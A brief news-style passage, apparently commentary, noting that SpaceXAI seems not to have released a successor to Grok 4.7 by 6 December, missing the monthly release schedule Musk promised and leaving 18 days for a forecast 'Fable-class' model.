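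SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have released a successor to Grok 4.7 by 6 December. If it hadn't, it had missed both October and November in the monthly schedule Musk promised in June, and had 18 days left to produce the Fable-class model he had forecast.
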